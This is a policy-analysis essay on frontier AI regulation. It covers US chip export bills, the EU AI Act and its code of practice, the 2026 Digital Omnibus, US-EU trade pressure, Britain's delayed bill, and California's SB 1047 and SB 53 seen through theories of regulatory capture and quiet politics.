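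In late October the press reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. American intelligence officials believed the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer already facing allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board. Lau and colleagues think his return added momentum to the bills, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some overseas customers to use software that can track chips, which made it harder to argue that tracking was infeasible.

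The election may also have mattered. Once Democrats had won both chambers, opponents of the bills could expect the next Congress to be at least as strict, so they had less reason to delay, though this is only an inference about their motives. Both the scandal and the election came months after senators had put the bills in their package, so neither can explain why the bills were included. They may explain why the bills survived the final negotiations when the GAIN AI Act did not, but the content and committee votes also differed, and Nvidia had a smaller stake in China by then. Two cases are too few to show which difference was decisive.

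### Offering chips in return for safety

If AI OVERWATCH becomes law, the president will be unable for a while to offer China the best American chips, either in trade talks or in return for safety commitments. Some researchers have proposed trading chips for safety commitments. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI governance, called for the United States and its allies to start an arrangement named Chips for Peace. Its members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them. They could share the chips themselves, or only access to what others make with them, such as a finished model.

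The name comes from Atoms for Peace, a programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. The United States helped other countries use nuclear energy for civilian purposes if they promised not to use the help for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 to promote civilian uses and monitor them. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

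Governments have already exchanged access to chips for promises, though not promises about model safety. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as it sought American chips and investment. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited the number of advanced chips most countries could buy. A government that matched American export controls and security standards could have doubled its limit. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before most of its requirements took effect.

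### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A simple model shows when a country benefits from keeping such a bargain. Suppose the country gains *v* from each year's supply of chips and gives up *c* by following the safety rules. If it breaks the rules, inspectors catch it with probability *q*, and the suppliers then withhold the next year's chips with probability *w*. Other chips can replace a share *s* of what it loses. The country does better by complying if *q* × *w* × *v* × (1 − *s*) exceeds *c*.

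| Detection *q* | Withholding *w* | Substitutes *s* | Expected loss if *v* = 5 | Does it comply if *c* = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 2.5 | Yes |
| 50% | 70% | 0% | 1.75 | No |
| 50% | 100% | 60% | 1 | No |
| 90% | 100% | 60% | 1.8 | No |

The numbers are invented, and a longer cut-off would deter more. But the last row shows that even very good inspections can't save the deal if the buyer has a fairly good alternative.

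Nuclear inspectors can measure how much plutonium a country has and compare it with how much it should have. The atomic agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors can count chips too, and the Chip Security Act would help to locate them. But knowing that a chip is in Malaysia doesn't show who is renting it or whether it is training a dangerous model. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check the copies from a sample of chips against the developer's records. This might show how much compute went into a model, but somebody would still have to test what the model can do, and developers would have to trust the inspectors with valuable secrets.

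Export controls on both nuclear technology and AI chips are weaker when buyers can find substitutes. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, with heavy water from the United States. The United States later stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, and France took over. Advanced AI chips currently have fewer makers than reactor fuel, which gives suppliers more leverage, though Huawei's sales reduce that leverage, at least over China. The MATCH Act could preserve some of it by making Chinese chips harder to produce, but it would also give China more reason to build its own chipmaking machines.

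The offer is also hard to withdraw once the chips have arrived. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, but a data centre can run the same chips for several years and use the models trained on them indefinitely. The supplier can still refuse to send newer chips or to maintain the old ones. Renting out computing power or selling access to a model would be easier to stop and would give the buyer less ability to train a frontier model of its own, so a government worried about depending on the United States would find these options less attractive. Because the Diffusion Rule lasted only four months, such a government might also want Congress to write the offer into law before it accepts burdensome inspections.

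## European rules for AI models, industrial policy and trade

In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the directly elected Parliament and the Council of national governments then have to agree on its text. The EU has no filibuster, annual defence bill or president with a veto. If European governments also shield their own AI developers from rules, and European legislators also attach extra demands to a bill that has to pass, American institutions can't fully explain the same behaviour in Washington.

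### France, Germany and Italy against binding duties

The Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021 regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. ChatGPT came out while Parliament was working on the proposal, and in June 2023 Parliament voted to add duties for developers of the general-purpose models behind such products.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against this. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its limits. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the danger came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself.

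The weakness of this argument is that a company building a hiring tool on somebody else's model usually can't inspect how the developer trained it or fix its faults. Without duties on the developer, the burden would fall on its customers, many of them smaller European firms. A group of AI experts warned the German government that an act that didn't cover these models would be a "historic failure".

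The governments also had companies to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old, had a former French digital minister, Cédric O, as an adviser. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just announced more than $500 million in funding, much of it from German industry. Both lobbied against the duties. This looks like Wilson's client politics, although the clients wanted to be spared a rule rather than given money.

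The Council's voting system gave France, Germany and Italy a strong position. A law like the AI Act needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, so four governments with more than 35 per cent can block it. The three have about 47 per cent between them and needed only one more government to block the Act. By comparison, California, Texas and Florida have over a quarter of the American population but only six of the 100 senators.

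### The compromise of December 2023

Negotiators agreed on two levels of binding duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer whose model poses a "systemic risk" must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These heavier duties start at the act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, though the Commission can also apply them to smaller models. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

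The three governments lost on the main question, but the compromise addressed many of their concerns. At the time, GPT-4 was probably above the threshold, and no European model was known to be. Developers that released their models openly, as Mistral often did, were exempt from some documentation duties unless their models posed a systemic risk. The act also let developers use a code of practice to show compliance, which preserved a little of the joint paper's idea.

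All 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would keep Europe independent of American technology companies.

The European rules still go further than the American ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares them with state laws and bills up to June 2026 and finds that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law. The EU's training-compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and its list of risks includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The basic method is similar, though, as both require developers to write a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks.

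### A code of practice in three chapters

The European Commission published the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with comments from about a thousand participants. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes three separately authored chapters.

| Chapter | Experts who led the drafting | Which developers need it |
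|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, both computer scientists | All |
| Copyright | Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, both law professors | All |
| Safety and security | Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake and six others | Those whose models pose a systemic risk |

The code's safety chapter makes the act's general duties much more specific. The act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines of 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. Under the code, developers should also generally have outside experts evaluate their models, except those similar to models already shown to be safe.

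About 26 companies initially signed the Commission's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list has since shrunk to 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Some smaller firms may have signed only two chapters, because the safety chapter is optional for companies without a systemic-risk model. Elon Musk's xAI is listed separately because it signed only the safety chapter.

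Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice at all. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", in a statement quoted in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories either.

A company that doesn't sign the code of practice must still obey the act. Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the threshold for the heavier duties, so Meta has those duties whether or not it signs. Signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

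### Did copyright get in the way of safety?

Copyright campaigners may have helped defend the safety duties in 2023. Authors' and performers' groups wanted developers to disclose their training data, so they had their own reason to defend binding rules against the French, German and Italian paper. They were also better organized and better known than AI safety researchers, but there is no good evidence that they changed any government's vote.

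By 2025 the copyright rules had become more of a burden. The experts finished the AI Act's code of practice about ten weeks after the 2 May deadline, partly because copyright holders and developers disagreed strongly. Developers were also disputing the safety chapter, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to copyright.

The clearest case is xAI, which praised the safety chapter and called the copyright chapter an overreach. If the Commission had insisted that developers sign all of the code or none of it, xAI would probably have signed nothing. Suppose the safety chapter is worth 3 to a developer in reduced scrutiny and the copyright chapter is worth −5. The developer would reject the whole code at −2 but accept the safety chapter alone at 3. This is Sebenius's point about adding an issue that burdens one side too much. Separate chapters let xAI leave that issue out.

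Meta's refusal is weaker evidence because its objections were general, and it might have turned down a code on safety alone. The separate chapters also disadvantaged copyright holders, since a developer that badly wanted the benefits of signing might have accepted the copyright chapter if signing had required it. Putting copyright in the code seems to have done the safety duties little harm, mainly because companies could refuse one chapter and sign another.

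### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

Most of the AI Act concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or border control and safety components in lifts and toys. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the duties for these systems and for general-purpose models by two years. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the high-risk duties.

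The final text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that technical standards were late and that governments had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. It took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first set of high-risk duties would have applied.

| Provision | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
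| Duties for high-risk systems in products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The August date gave negotiators leverage, much as a must-pass bill does. Almost nobody wanted companies to face duties without standards explaining how to meet them, so anyone with another demand could hold out for it. A round of talks in April failed over which products to exempt from the act, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks.

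Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports that Parliament wanted to remove 12 product laws from the AI Act's direct scope, but the Council accepted only one, on machinery. The machinery exemption was a key German demand, although Parliament's lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, denied that it was a concession to Germany alone and said that many European companies had complained. The Commission must still write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Negotiators also restored a duty for companies to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

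Parliament also got a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material. The ban followed a scandal over such images from Grok, xAI's chatbot. In a statement published in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, another of Parliament's negotiators, called the ban on "nudification" apps a key part of Parliament's mandate. But Spain, with support from Slovenia, had pushed for a similar ban inside the Council, so Parliament may not have had to give up much to get it. The ban also made the package easier to defend to voters than a delay alone would have been.

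Critics accused the EU of "caving in to Big Tech" (Reuters, 2026). The delay benefited large technology companies, but it also benefited European manufacturers and every employer that uses hiring software. The duties for the most capable models, which fall almost entirely on large technology companies, did not change.

The Omnibus made two smaller changes that affect those developers. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the EU through formal approval, and now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also gained sole authority over most products that a company builds on its own model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A developer of a popular chatbot will therefore deal mainly with one regulator.

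The frontier duties probably survived because they were already in force and had a code to explain them, so the argument about missing standards did not apply to them. They also affect few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European ones. This second reason is an inference, but it fits Wilson's expectation that those burdened by a rule will organize against it.

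### Public money for computing power

The EU has been subsidizing compute at the same time. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", centres built around public supercomputers where start-ups and researchers can get computing time. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By June, groups in 16 countries had submitted 76 expressions of interest. With five sites at most, this money will be harder to spread across countries than the smaller grants for AI factories.

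If each chip performs a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one gigafactory could reach the EU's threshold in about three days. The subsidy could therefore produce a model subject to the heavier duties.

The Commission's plans for gigafactories dealt mainly with energy use, secure supply chains, European control and access for smaller companies. They did not make funding depend on separate frontier safety tests. A developer that trained a large model at a gigafactory would still be subject to the safety duties, as with CalCompute in California.

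The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) attaches a security condition to trade in AI chips. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from reaching "destinations of concern". The United States would try to make the exports easier once the requirements were in place. This condition on access to compute concerns who might obtain the chips and does not require anybody to test a model.

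### What Washington threatened and what the EU conceded

That joint statement, issued on 21 August 2025, set out a wider trade deal in which the United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent. American negotiators had wanted changes to the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content online. PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025) notes that the statement mentions neither.

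The EU made some digital concessions. It confirmed that it would not charge online platforms for using telecoms networks, and it agreed with the United States not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. They also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" without saying what these were. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that digital laws had been kept out of the talks. Brussels Signal (2025) points out that the vague wording could still let the United States challenge the AI Act.

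The EU was prepared to bargain over other regulations in a trade deal, but it refused to include its digital laws. In the same statement, it promised to ease the burden of its laws on deforestation, carbon tariffs and corporate responsibility for supply chains. It also committed to propose changes to the rules on when companies can be sued over their supply chains.

Four days later Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. In December 2025 the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million, and the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Fortune (2025) lists SAP, Siemens, Spotify and Mistral among the possible targets. Mistral, which had lobbied against the EU's rules for AI models two years earlier, now risked US penalties over other EU digital rules.

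The dispute grew in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million. Trump, objecting to fines on technology companies, announced an investigation under Section 301, a law that lets the United States retaliate against trade practices it judges unfair, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). The administration has also criticized the code of practice, but most of its specific threats have been about platform rules, fines and taxes. The Commission could not fine a developer over a general-purpose model before August 2026, so there has been little chance to see how Washington would react to such a fine.

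Trade pressure may have more effect on enforcement than on the text of laws. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, a Romanian article, relays a Financial Times report that Trump's tariff threats had influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies over the previous 18 months. An unnamed official said the EU avoided unnecessary provocations in technology. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied that such pressure stopped it from opening investigations. The Commission both decides whether to fine American developers and negotiates trade for all 27 member countries, so it would have to deal with any tariffs that followed a fine.

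Washington's leverage also depends on the EU's voting rules. In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, revived the idea of a European tax on large digital companies, and the State Department objected at once. According to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, a new EU tax needs every government's agreement, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands were reluctant. The United States could therefore block the tax by persuading one government, whereas it would normally need at least four to block a change to the AI Act in the Council. A government could also fear losing the trade deal. The administration had just proposed new tariffs of 20 to 40 per cent on major trading partners but planned to keep to lower rates where an agreement set them, according to LB.ua's *Трамп застеріг ЄС від запровадження загальноєвропейського податку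 для технологічних гігантів* (2026).

### The British bill that never came

Labour won the British election of 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The government restated the promise more vaguely that July but has still not introduced a bill. A British government with a large majority can usually pass the laws it wants, so nothing like the US Senate filibuster explains the delay.

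In December 2024 the British government proposed to let developers train AI models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians and authors campaigned against this, and in 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended an unrelated data bill to make developers disclose which works they had used. The government got the bill through in June by promising to report on the subject. By then ministers favoured a broader AI bill covering both copyright and safety, which delayed the safety rules by tying them to the much harder dispute over copyright.

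Washington's part in the delay is less certain. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put off the bill to stay close to the Trump administration, but its sources were unnamed Labour figures. That month Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and some reporters saw Britain's refusal as a favour to Trump. The government said the declaration was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

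Britain seems to offer stronger evidence than the EU against combining copyright with safety, because British ministers had no separate chapter to go ahead with. But their bill was already late before they decided to widen it, so the copyright dispute can explain only part of the delay.

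## How frontier safety rules stay technical

Britain's AI bill stalled partly because ministers tied safety to copyright. California's legislature kept copyright out of its two main frontier safety bills and passed them both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024, after an argument that drew in members of Congress and Hollywood actors. He signed the second, SB 53, a year later with much less controversy. SB 53 also required much less of developers, so its success is not clear evidence that safety rules do better when few people are watching.

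### Attention and complexity

Lowi and Wilson explained the politics of a policy by what it hands out or imposes and whom it affects. In a 1986 article, the American political scientist William Gormley looked instead at how much the public cares about an issue and how hard it is to understand. He described four patterns of regulatory politics. The AI decisions in the last column are illustrations.

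| Public attention | Complexity | Gormley's name | Who tends to decide | An AI decision that roughly fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Street-level politics | Inspectors and the businesses they visit | Whether a shop has labelled its chatbot as a machine |
| Low | High | Board room politics | Regulated firms and senior officials | How to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities |
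| High | Low | Hearing room politics | Politicians, citizens' groups and journalists | A moratorium on data centres |
| High | High | Operating room politics | Politicians and technical professionals | Whether to suspend a model after a serious accident |

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, compared the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, and organized managers usually got the ones they wanted. Managers had less control over executive pay, which angered voters. Culpepper attributed their success on takeovers to lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. *Quiet politics* (2011), a blog post about the book, quotes his definition of salience as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues".

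Ten years later, Culpepper (2021) qualified the theory in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, arguing that business can win a noisy fight if it stays united and finds a good argument. In Switzerland, for example, business associations helped to defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small firms. Business can also lose its advantage in a quiet fight if companies disagree, because legislators then hear from competing experts.

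Both theories predict that developers will have a lot of influence over frontier safety rules as long as the public ignores those rules. If public attention rises, Culpepper would expect developers to lose some of that influence. On Gormley's theory, the issue would move from "board room" to "operating room" politics, where politicians take more interest but still depend on specialists, many of whom work for the developers.

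Attention to a rule can also change while the rule stays the same. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, Glenn Morgan and Christian Ibsen's introduction to a set of articles on Culpepper's theory, argues that an issue's salience is socially constructed, not fixed. For example, a test for dangerous capabilities attracts little interest until somebody connects it to an accident.

### Rules that affect few companies

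Compute thresholds do a lot to keep frontier safety rules obscure. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI, which estimates developers' compute use, listed only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026. xAI made two of them and OpenAI the third. The true number is probably higher, because developers often don't disclose their compute. Even so, a law with this threshold affects only a handful of companies. Most businesses in the state have no reason to read the bill, and its sponsor can tell worried start-ups that they are exempt.

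The form of the threshold can matter as much as the number, in ways that developers' lawyers would notice but few voters would. SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations would take a single chip about 69 million hours. If an hour on a chip costs $2, the training costs about $139 million and the bill applies. If the price falls below about $1.44, the training costs less than $100 million and the bill no longer applies. SB 53 has no cost test, so cheaper chips will bring more models within its scope, but its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

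Lawmakers can also require developers to publish a safety plan instead of setting a standard for them to meet. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but has little power over one that promises very little. A developer that promises monthly tests and misses one is in more legal danger than one that never promised them. This approach also lets legislators avoid a public argument over how large a chance of a mass-casualty attack is acceptable. They would have to decide that to set the standard themselves, and people don't need technical expertise to have an opinion about it.

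*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a better reason to start with flexible duties. It argues that detailed rules would soon be out of date because the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are still new. It recommends starting with broad principles, for example that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and making most of the rules more specific over time. But it also assumes that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, so it recommends that regulators and third parties watch compliance closely and that governments urgently build up expertise. SB 53 has the flexibility but not much of the oversight. Developers report incidents to the state's emergency office, and the attorney general can sue them, but no California agency has to judge whether a framework is good enough.

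Standards bodies make some of the remaining decisions. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain how its framework takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. The people who write those standards therefore help decide what the law means in practice. Many of them work for companies, since few other people can spare the time.

Expert groups also do much of the drafting. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a report on frontier AI policy. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill, was one of its three leaders. The report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, outside testing of models and protection for whistleblowers. Culpepper warns that expert committees favour business when companies appoint many of the members or when company managers sit on the committees. The California group came mainly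 from universities, but CSIS notes that the same few developers commented on almost every frontier proposal in the United States and Europe.

The independent experts overlap too. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the California report and the EU's code of practice. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 before helping to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter. With so few people involved, one legislature can quickly learn from another's mistakes, but the same assumptions may go unchallenged in several places.

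### SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of the largest models, companies that rent out large computing clusters, and auditors | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue |
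| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Required every year | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it uses outside evaluators |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
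| Leading developers | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave it qualified support | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI and Meta had reservations but reacted mildly once Newsom signed it |

The bills differed most on liability. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a developer after its model contributed to a serious harm, or when one was imminent, and a court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to show only that a developer failed to publish or report something, made a false statement or broke its own framework. This is easier to prove but covers much less. For a model with $500 million of training compute, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Neither bill prevented victims from suing for negligence under ordinary law.

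SB 1047 also went further than European law. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found it too burdensome. The EU's legislators never seriously considered a mandatory shutdown capability or duties for companies that supply computing power.

Supporters of SB 1047 included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. Opponents included venture capital firms, most of the large developers and several Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. They argued that the bill would harm start-ups, academic researchers and people who release their models openly. The thresholds exempted nearly all start-ups, but start-ups rely on open models, whose developers would have had some responsibility for what others did with modified copies.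 The argument about small firms played much the same role as in the Swiss vote on inheritance tax.

SB 1047 received heavy press coverage, but there is little evidence that it mattered to the average voter, which is what Culpepper means by salience. Polls commissioned by the bill's supporters and opponents gave opposite results depending on how they described it, so most people probably had no firm opinion. The people who argued about it publicly were mainly in technology, politics and entertainment. By Culpepper's definition, both bills had low salience, and business did fairly well out of both. But his theory doesn't easily explain why the legislature passed SB 1047 over the objections of most large developers. Wilson's theory explains that better, since Wiener had taken up a cause with widespread benefits and concentrated costs.

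Newsom's stated reasons for the veto also don't explain why he signed SB 53. His veto message objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, and its revenue test excludes smaller developers from the main duties. An earlier draft would have told the attorney general to propose a way of covering smaller developers if they posed a catastrophic risk, but the legislature dropped that clause before Newsom signed the bill. SB 53's lighter duties and the weaker opposition from industry probably mattered more to him than its scope.

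### New York, Illinois and outside audits

Other states have mostly followed SB 53. The table gives the position in June 2026, when the last two bills were still pending.

| Law or bill | Outside audit | Whistleblower protection | Usual deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional | Yes | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional | No | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required | Yes | 15 days |
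| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Optional | Yes | 15 days |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Required | Yes | Left to the developer |

New York's RAISE Act began much closer to SB 1047. The first version required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. An early version also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS attributes this clause to the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a capable and apparently inexpensive Chinese model. The version the legislature passed that June would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

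None of these provisions is in the final law. Hochul negotiated amendments before she signed it, and the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and added a state office to oversee developers. It also adopted California's revenue test and definition of a catastrophe, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100.

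Illinois added the most with SB 315, which resembles SB 53 but requires outside audits and places duties on the auditors. California's legislature added a similar audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. An audit requirement also failed in New York, but the FRONTIER Act would require audits of the larger developers nationally. None of the later bills in the table includes the shutdown requirement.

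California legislators have also considered a much larger role for auditors. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits over harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar exchange of certification for legal protection. It argues that a central regulator could fall under the influence of AI companies, but also of professions that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and teaching, which might want to hold the technology back.

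Private certification creates a conflict of interest because developers choose and pay their certifiers, who may then compete to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. The state could withdraw its approval from a lax certifier, but officials would need enough expertise to recognize one, and their lack of expertise is a large part of the case for delegating the work.

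### Who supplies the expertise

Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, warns that in AI this expertise often comes from dominant technology companies, which "are not disinterested". Two empirical studies now examine how much this matters in American AI policy.

The first, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, relied on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024, mostly with American academics, think-tank experts and current or former congressional staff. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence. This definition excludes lobbying alone and bad laws that industry had no part in.

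In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, for example by steering discussion towards particular risks. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A British expert said that such discussions turn a political question into a technocratic one and leave out civil society groups.

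Most of the experts feared capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, although public debate often focuses on that danger. Most did not think capture had already happened. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before any state had passed a frontier safety law, so they show what well-placed observers expected rather than what companies achieved.

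The second study examined written comments to federal agencies, which generally have to invite and consider comments before they issue a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, issued by ten agencies. They dropped comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with duplicates and supplementary files, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

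Companies cited fewer sources in their comments than any other type of organization, which suggests that they were not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups and government bodies had more than twice as many citations, and those from trade associations had 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as companies, perhaps because companies leave the legal arguments to them.

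Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone. But citations are a poor measure of expertise, because a developer that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing and still tell an agency more than anybody else could. The researchers suggest that some commenters rely on their own authority instead of outside sources. This can work for a company if officials defer to it, so the result is compatible with Culpepper's theory. The study also covers AI policy in general and did not measure whether any comment changed a rule.

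More than half of the 779 commenters in one part of the study cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of them made 55 per cent of these self-citations. Those 38 were thirteen civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. About 42 per cent of citations to research articles were to papers that had not been peer reviewed when the comment was submitted. An agency without its own specialists would find it hard to judge those papers, whoever wrote them.

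Researchers have proposed several remedies. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and independent funding for AI research. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, cites calls in other industries for binding rules on how companies and officials deal with each other.

### For and against obscurity

SB 1047 doesn't give much support to the argument that safety rules should be kept quiet so that specialists can correct them more easily, before politicians have taken public positions. Wiener made his most important corrections to the bill at the height of the publicity. In August 2024, after objections from Anthropic and others, he dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The expert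 report that influenced SB 53 also exists only because of the fight over SB 1047.

Obscurity may also help a bill win votes from both parties. The California Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, before most of the publicity. But the later fight was more among Democrats than between the parties. Pelosi opposed the bill, while Musk, by then campaigning for Donald Trump, supported it. Democrats also had large majorities in both chambers, so Wiener did not need Republican votes for either bill. A state with a divided legislature would be a better test of whether obscurity helps.

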